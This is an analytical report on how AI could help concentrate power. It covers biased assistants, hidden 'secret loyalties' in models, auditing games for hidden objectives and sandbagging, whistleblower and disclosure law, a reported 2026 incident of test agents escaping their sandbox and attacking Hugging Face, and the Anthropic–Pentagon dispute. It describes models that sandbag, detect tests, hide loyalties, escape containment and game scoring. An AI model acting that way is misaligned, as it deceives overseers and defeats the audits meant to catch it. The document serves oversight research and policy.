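A company whose assistant people use every day already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A usurper who could influence such an assistant would come closer to the last row of the table, and he could repeat the message.

In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. People tended to move towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. This experiment models a biased adviser better than the campaign experiments do, because participants chose what to ask.

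Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours describes an invented scenario in which a president wants to block a merger between two leading AI companies. Government advisers rely on the companies' own models, which predict economic collapse if he goes ahead. When citizens ask their personal AI assistants, made by the same companies, the assistants argue that the merger is good for the country, and the plan to block it is quietly dropped. She adds that the bias need not be deliberate, since careless training could also make an assistant favour its maker.

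In her interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi doubted this because she expected most people to realise that ChatGPT might not be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but they learned which parts to trust. Hadshar accepted that an obviously bad assistant might do little harm because people would stop using it. She is concerned about an assistant with a milder bias that is still useful enough for people to keep using.

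In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. This wariness of bias offers some protection against a dishonest assistant, but a usurper could also use it to weaken an honest one by accusing any AI that contradicts him of working for the opposition. Knowing that a message comes from AI seems to matter less. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

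### Hadshar's account of epistemic interference

Biased advisers are one part of what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, and secrecy is another. Even honest companies and officials may find it hard to describe an AI system's abilities without revealing sensitive information.

Speed makes this worse. Hadshar expects competition to push developers towards military and research systems first, so tools that help people understand events may arrive later. Until then, the people with the best systems might be the only ones able to follow what is happening.

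Unequal access could continue after that. Today, a rich organisation that wants to understand a complicated question has to pay human analysts and wait for their work. Hadshar expects that it will later be able to run millions of AI copies on the question at once, while the public uses weaker models with less data. A government or company could then understand a crisis long before its opponents did, even if no one lied.

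Powerful people could use AI to manipulate particular decision-makers. Hadshar imagines a separate campaign for every member of the US Congress, with arguments tailored to that member, offers of money and AI help with re-election. Montesinos needed an office, a bookkeeper and videotapes to control politicians, and AI could do much of that work.

The persuasion experiments support only part of this account, showing that AI can change opinions and that people often miss its errors. Hadshar's claims about secrecy, speed and unequal access rest mainly on reasoning about future systems, and she calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes to concentrated power she describes. She also thinks human defences may already be good enough to withstand AI manipulation.

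### Judges, journalists and legislators

Hadshar argues that some small groups, such as journalists and the US Supreme Court, may be more important checks than the general public. She expects that in 10 or 20 years they will depend on AI to get and analyse information, because nobody will be able to keep up with the volume of material without it.

The historical cases support her emphasis on small groups. In Peru, Montesinos needed ten opposition members for a majority in Congress. In South Korea, three dissenting justices would have returned Yoon to office. A campaign to influence so few people does not have to reach a large audience.

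But the experiments provide little evidence about whether such a campaign would work. Their participants were members of the public discussing issues they had no duty to decide. A judge has weeks to check a claim, with help from colleagues and clerks, and opposing lawyers will attack it.

A shared research tool may be more dangerous than a persuasive chatbot. Suppose all the clerks at a constitutional court use the same assistant to summarise evidence, and it omits a general's testimony that the president told him to remove legislators by force. The judges would not feel that anyone was trying to persuade them. Opposing lawyers would probably point out the omission, unless they used the same assistant. Courts and newsrooms could lower this risk cheaply by using tools from competing suppliers and having people read a sample of the original documents.

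### Why misinformation may matter less than people fear

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated. They said false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, but had limited influence because few people wanted them. Most people got their news from established sources, so additional false stories would not reach a larger audience.

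AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against people in 2026 were more accurate than the people, and others were much less accurate. Comparisons with a perfectly informed public can mislead, because ordinary political campaigns are often selective too.

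Hadshar shares some of this hope, but she thinks people will increasingly get their news through AI assistants, which could filter even a reliable newspaper. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, add that economic trends in media and technology threaten trustworthy news sources that are already weak, which worries them more than the spread of fake content.

The sceptics' argument is also limited because relying on familiar news sources protects people only while those sources are independent. In Hungary, Orbán's allies bought hundreds of established outlets, and in Peru, Montesinos paid the owners of the main television channels. AI does not automatically favour the truth either. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that it could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

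The sceptics' argument is stronger for elections in the near future, because changes in opinion fade, voters are hard to reach, and both sides can use the tools. It is weaker for a country where one group controls the AI assistants and most of the press, because the sceptics' optimism depends largely on competition between sources.

### Noticing a power grab and acting together

Persuasion experiments begin by telling participants what the issue is, but opponents of a secret or gradual takeover would first have to notice that it is happening. An AI assistant that never mentioned a new decree could delay their response without changing anyone's opinion of the decree.

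Whether people act together also depends on what they expect of one another. The army officer in the South Korean example would refuse only if he thought there was more than a 40 per cent chance that his colleagues would refuse too. If forged messages lowered his estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, he would obey. An experiment that measured his opinion of the coup before and after he read the messages would record no effect.

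AI might also help people find out that others agree with them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose using it to summarise thousands of contributions to a public debate and identify where people agree. They cite the experiments in which Braley, Lenz and colleagues corrected what American partisans believed about each other. Seeing a reliable count of how many colleagues would refuse an illegal order might give officials the common knowledge they need. They would have to trust whoever ran the count to report it honestly and keep their names secret.

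Researchers could test this directly by giving groups of people a stream of simulated news in which a government gradually takes control of its courts. Some groups would have an honest AI assistant, some a biased one, and some none. The researchers would mainly measure how soon each group noticed, and how many of its members then took an action that required a personal sacrifice and would succeed only if enough others took it too.

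## Secrecy inside AI developers: audits, whistleblowers and late disclosure

Before people can resist a power grab, somebody has to find out about it. Yoon announced martial law on television and Orbán's government published its laws, but a plot inside an AI company or a classified government project might leave nothing for a journalist or a judge to see. An auditor could discover that an AI system follows the wrong people's orders, an employee could report the plot, or a law could require the developer to disclose what had happened. All three checks depend on information that the plotters may control.

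### Why a secret loyalty is hard to find

Engineers can read the instructions in an ordinary computer program, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers whom the model would help in a crisis. If a model has a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, auditors usually have to observe the model acting on it to detect it.

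How hard that is depends on the kind of loyalty. The online summary *a research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies them by how often they are active and how much the model decides for itself. A model with a narrow loyalty does one fixed thing when it receives a particular signal. A model with a broad loyalty looks for openings in every conversation and chooses whatever would most help the person it serves. The broad kind would be more useful to someone trying to seize power, but it would also give auditors more behaviour to notice.

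Suppose a model's secret loyalty affects one conversation in 10,000, and an auditor always recognises it when it appears. After 1,000 test conversations, the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 conversations, which is practical if software runs the tests. But if the loyalty appears only in a real constitutional crisis, and the model can tell a real crisis from a staged one, no number of tests will reveal it. Models can already sometimes detect when someone is testing them.

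Volkswagen used a similar trick in diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. Their software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted, so the cars passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the extra pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the fraud public in September 2015. Auditors of AI would also like to test a model in conditions it treats as real use, but simulating a coup convincingly is much harder than arranging a road test.

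A secret loyalty has to be to someone, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this makes looking for one more manageable than looking for every way a model might go wrong. Auditors can list the people most likely to benefit, such as the developer's chief executive or a head of state, and compare how the model treats them with how it treats others. For example, they might ask it to assess a merger that would enrich the chief executive, then change the names and ask again.

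In July 2025, it emerged without a formal audit that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from information the model had about its own origins. The behaviour was easy to confirm because users could see Grok's searches, but someone who deliberately made a model loyal to a particular person would try to hide such evidence.

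Nobody has yet shown that a model can plot on a person's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do so, but may gain them soon. Simpler tampering that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular signal is already possible.

### From one generation to the next

A secret loyalty could pass from one model to the next because AI companies increasingly use existing models to build new ones. A model may write code for its successor, prepare or grade training material, and help run the safety tests.

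Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups concludes that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may come long before an army buys an AI system. Even if a defence ministry inspected a new system thoroughly, the company's internal models might already have been disloyal for several generations and have worked hard to help it pass. If one company were far ahead of the rest, it might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to check its own product.

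Discovering a secret loyalty late might not undo the damage. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which foreign agents tamper with a popular AI coding system. The developer finds out nine months later, after banks, armed forces and government agencies have installed code written by the system. Since nobody can tell which code is safe, they have to replace years of work. A government that found a secret loyalty in its military systems would have a worse problem, because it might need those systems for protection while it replaced them.

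Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers restrict who may alter a model, keep logs that nobody can erase, check where training data came from, examine the finished model, and monitor it in use so that they can block harmful actions even if they never find the cause. They consider all these defences seriously underdeveloped. The access restrictions and logs would also have to restrain the company's own leaders, who can normally tell the security staff what to do.

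### Teams that searched for a hidden aim

Researchers test auditors by giving them models with something deliberately hidden in them. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published one of these "auditing games", in which four teams investigated a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, whereas a successful team could also examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

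Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A sandbagging model hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose, as a secretly loyal model might. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones that behaved oddly. Another team had 160 working hours to tell them apart, then 80 more in which it could also train the models.

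Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI system so they could repeat the test many times. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

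| Experiment | What the auditors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Access differed between four teams | Three teams found the hidden objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training | Read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Also train the models on sample answers | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
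| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic auditor | Chat with the model | Correct guess in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | Also have another AI generate many varied prompts | Correct guess in 58.0% of runs |

The auditors in the sandbagging game at first missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. This was worse than random guessing, which would have classified two or three of the five models correctly on average. False accusations matter in a political crisis because a public that has heard several may ignore a true one.

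In the sandbagging game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question also restored its full ability on that kind of question. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A developer could use this method as a precaution without accusing anyone. But it requires a question with a known right answer, and an auditor who suspects a secret loyalty may not know in which situation the model's behavior needs correcting.

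More access to a model's internal workings did not always help auditors in AuditBench. The tools that examined a model's internal activity performed worse than the best methods of questioning it, and one of them reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3 per cent. Auditors sometimes misread useful evidence or followed false leads. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It averaged 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

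These percentages don't measure how often auditors detect secret loyalties. The AuditBench averages cover all 14 behaviours, and a model that flatters every user is much easier to catch than one that waits for a rare occasion. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment by Lamerton and Roger that looked specifically at models with narrow loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking a model directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

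*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results from deliberately altered models may not apply to problems that arise by accident in training. This objection is weaker for secret loyalties, because someone would put them in the model on purpose. Taylor and colleagues say that their game represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. But such a developer could put in more effort than the researchers, who made narrow, low-effort changes to existing models. Those changes may leave traces that a company in control of the entire training process could avoid.

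An auditor might instead look at the work that went into a model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a researcher carried out projects on ten questions, sabotaging some and doing others honestly. Auditors read the full record of one project at a time and struggled to catch the sabotage. This matters because companies may one day rely on such records to supervise AI systems that do their research, and a complete record helps only if its readers can recognise sabotage in it.

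### A developer far ahead of its auditors

In these experiments the auditors were about as well equipped as the people who hid something from them. In AuditBench the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an advantage because it was newer and generally more capable than the Llama 3.3 models it investigated. The auditors also knew that something was hidden. An outside inspector of a leading AI company might have weaker AI than the company, no particular reason to be suspicious and no proof that she was testing the model the company used internally.

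Repeated audits improve the chance of finding a hidden loyalty if each audit is independent of the others. At a 58 per cent chance of detection per model generation, a loyalty would survive three generations about 7 per cent of the time. At 22 per cent, the figure for the hardest AuditBench models, it would survive about 47 per cent of the time. But auditors who use the same tools each time will probably miss the same thing again, and a company whose lead is growing will become harder to audit with every generation.

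A dishonest company could also falsify the evidence. Goyal and colleagues studied a simple case, in which a developer reports a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In tests on 1,500 small models, auditors detected the deception much better when they could see the model's internal activity as well as its output. Faking many consistent stages of a calculation is harder than faking one final answer. The models were tiny compared with commercial ones, but the result supports giving auditors access to a model's internal activity when the company is under suspicion.

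The same researchers trained lie detectors on four large language models. Access to a little of a model's internal activity improved detection a good deal, but further access added little. The detectors did worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training, and this gap generally widened with more access. An auditor who studied known examples of disloyal models might have the same trouble with an unfamiliar one.

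Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since auditors could expose trade secrets or users' private data. One compromise is to place evaluators inside the company, where they see more but may become less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast them with a larger number of outside auditors, who have more independence but less access. A country worried about secret loyalties would want both, because a chief executive might win over the few evaluators inside the company, and the outside auditors might never see the relevant model.

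### Would someone inside speak?

A plot that auditors miss may still fail because someone reveals it. Peru's government began to fall when Montesinos's bookkeeper took a videotape out of his office. An AI company has many employees who can see parts of its work. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 92 per cent if 50 people know and 23 per cent if five know. In practice, employees influence each other, so a loyal group might stay silent together, and one resignation might lead to several.

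In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

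California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses part of that complaint. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must regularly share the reports it receives with directors and senior officers, except anyone the report accuses, an exception that is essential if the accused is the chief executive.

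However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a strange instruction while preparing training data might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general labour law. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

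Staff on a secret government project have fewer options, because publishing classified information is usually a crime. American intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can send it to Congress through the head of the agency. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on legal advice. Congress learned that it existed because the inspector general told the intelligence committees. The complaint became public on 26 September, 45 days after the officer submitted it.

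The 2019 whistleblower complaint reached Congress because the inspector general refused to keep quiet about it. It also described a phone call that several officials had heard and the White House had recorded in a memorandum. An employee who suspects that an AI model has a secret loyalty may have only an odd test result, which her superiors can explain as a mistake. She could be more useful if she had the right to ask an independent laboratory to test the model.

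### What developers must report

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public does not see these reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

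The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is useful because a secret loyalty would probably begin in internal models. But the company makes the assessment itself, so a chief executive who had ordered the loyalty would be in charge of the company that had to report it. The law also defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and does not mention a bloodless seizure of power.

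New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline: large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Because the deadline applies only after a company has recognised an incident, it does not help if the company never looks for secret loyalties.

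The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to specific deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other harms. As in California, the reports go to officials, and the public has no general right to see them.

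The AI Act has limited reach inside companies and governments. It mainly regulates models that developers place on the European market, and its preamble leaves out some models used purely for a company's internal processes. It also excludes the systems that a usurper would most want to control, those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Legislators can also require outside audits, which Illinois's SB 315 covers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, proposes audits of the leading developers. Goyal and colleagues argue that such rules should specify auditors' access to the model and how much data and computing power they receive, since the right combination depends on what they are looking for. An annual audit could miss several generations of models if a company trained a new one every few months.

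### Forty-four days after the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 gave some indication of how quickly outsiders learn what happens inside an AI developer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. The date comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

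| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out | 7 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports | 44 |

The attack was not an attempt to seize power. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the attack, so the delays only indicate what might happen if someone were plotting. A plotter would try to hide the attack, which could make the delays longer. But they could also be shorter, because a company has more reason to hurry over an attack that threatens the government than over one that has ended.

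Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face could monitor its own systems and was free to publish what it found. A secret loyalty might harm nobody until whoever it served made use of it, so until then there would be no victim to raise the alarm.

According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Even so, their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 of them joining the attack. Short visits can reveal much when a company keeps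 good records and lets investigators read them.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out some behaviour during evaluations. OpenAI's agents also breached Australian government websites, and the company published a statement, *How we will do better for Australia*, in September 2026. These incidents are too few to show how long developers usually take to disclose a problem, especially since nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

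Some past power grabs ended in less time than OpenAI took to learn what its agents had done. South Korea's parliament defeated martial law in six hours, and the Kapp Putsch lasted five days. Hitler removed the main legal checks on his power in 52 days, only slightly longer than the 44 days the public waited for a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. A plot to give an AI system a secret loyalty would probably take much longer to prepare than any of these coups, which would give auditors and employees more time to discover it before the system's master gave an order.

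## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use its model Claude, and the government responded by banning the company from federal work. Newspapers were reporting the conflict weeks before the ban and both sides argued their case in public, so nobody had to uncover it. The dispute was over contract terms, and neither side was trying to seize power. But someone trying to seize power would probably want AI for surveillance or armed force, so the case is a useful example of what happens when a supplier refuses to provide it for those purposes.

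### Two limits on the use of Claude

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer.

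Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

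Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

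At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to stop. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

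### What US law lets agencies do with data about Americans

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides still could not agree on a clause prohibiting both, partly because much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance is legal.

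The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search a home or tap a phone. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover records people have given to a business, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception, requiring a warrant when police demand a week or more of a phone's location history. The court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker.

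In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not need a warrant to use location data it had bought. The National Security Agency, also part of the Department of Defense, has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. A report for the director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, warned that data on sale covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

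Until recently, Americans had some protection from mass profiling because there were too few people to read the data. Suppose an agency has bought location and browsing records for ten million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's friends, beliefs and habits. Profiling everyone would take 5,000 analysts a year. If an AI model could produce each profile for ten cents, the whole job would cost $1 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agency could go from studying a few suspects to listing a government's critics without collecting new data or breaking any rule on how it obtained the data it had. Other laws would still restrict how it used the list.

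Anthropic wrote in the negotiations that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", so a promise to obey the law would not have met its concern. The position on weapons is similar. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department could change its 2023 directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Who should decide

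The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut the military's budget, and judges can rule a programme illegal, whereas Amodei was not elected. Company executives could also try to seize power, so giving a supplier a veto over the armed forces would not obviously make a democracy safer.

The department also worried that a commander under attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the technology will be available.

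Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the department makes military decisions. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and it believed the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The two positions are closer than the public argument suggested, since both sides accept that Anthropic may refuse a contract and that the department may buy from someone else. They disagree about whether a company can sell to the military while setting conditions on lawful use. The argument from accountability is strong on that question, but it is a weaker justification for the sanctions. Ending the contract would have removed Anthropic's influence over the department's operations, and barring defence contractors from all business with the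 company went far beyond that. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael answers that the department's suppliers also build weapons, and Anthropic's terms would restrict their work. That could justify keeping Claude out of weapons projects, but not Trump's order to agencies that have nothing to do with defence.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

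| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Suspended the sanctions, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
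| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, request for a rehearing undecided |

Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and a memo by Michael said the risk had increased partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before he declared Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to force it to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

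Michael had claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government could not support this claim in court and stopped defending it.

The judges in Washington nevertheless upheld the other designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The department had skipped a required procedure before the designation, but the majority considered this harmless.

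The two rulings are partly compatible because they applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Washington majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile intent. The majority held that the law before them did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it did.

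The judges also weighed similar evidence differently. The Washington majority relied on Claude's refusal, on one occasion, to answer government researchers. Lin had given that refusal little weight because the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. In Lin's account of what seems to be the same incident, an unnamed executive made a remark to a contractor, and Amodei then told the department that he had no objection.

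Lin issued her first order 27 days after Trump's announcement, which is quick for a court, but her final judgment took six months. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its other case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Nobody had reported a decision by early December.

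The courts removed the broadest sanctions, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The department can still exclude Claude from its own contracts and those of its suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create legal risks for contractors who use Claude. An executive with several overlapping powers can lose in one court and still get much of what it wanted by winning in another.

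### Press, employees and rival companies

Reporters learned of the dispute from unnamed people who knew about the talks, and published both sides' positions in January and February, so the press had told the public what was at stake before the government acted. But the publicity didn't restrain the department and may have provoked it. Lin found no suggestion in the government's records that Anthropic was untrustworthy until the talks became public. Hegseth then threatened the designation, and imposed it the day after Amodei publicly refused. The coverage had a lasting legal effect, though, because Anthropic could argue in California that the government had punished it for speaking.

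Employees of Anthropic's competitors also reacted quickly. On 13 March, two weeks after the ban, staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 people working in AI warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers, and Judge Lin cited their brief when she found that the sanctions threatened free speech. But filing a brief requires much less sacrifice than refusing to work on a military contract, and it puts less pressure on an employer.

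Technology companies' response was mixed. OpenAI made its deal with the department on the day of the ban. On 16 March four trade associations, including TechNet, asked the Washington court to hear their arguments for Anthropic, because their members feared similar treatment. They told the California court that customers had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. After the September ruling, one of the associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the meaning of a supply chain risk. The companies shared an interest in stopping the government from punishing a supplier, but this did not lead them to refuse the same work together.

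### Congress and public opinion

Congress passed both laws that Hegseth used. Section 3252 was a response to the danger of foreign attacks on military computer systems. It requires the defence secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to notify congressional committees, but it does not give the committees power to block the decision. Hegseth notified the committees by letter in March but did not say what less intrusive measures he had considered.

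Besides reviewing the sanctions, Congress could pass a law on how agencies may analyse purchased data and how much control humans must keep over weapons. This would satisfy both the government, which wants elected representatives to make the decision, and Anthropic, which wants the law to catch up with the technology. The failure of the 2024 bill suggests that this could take years.

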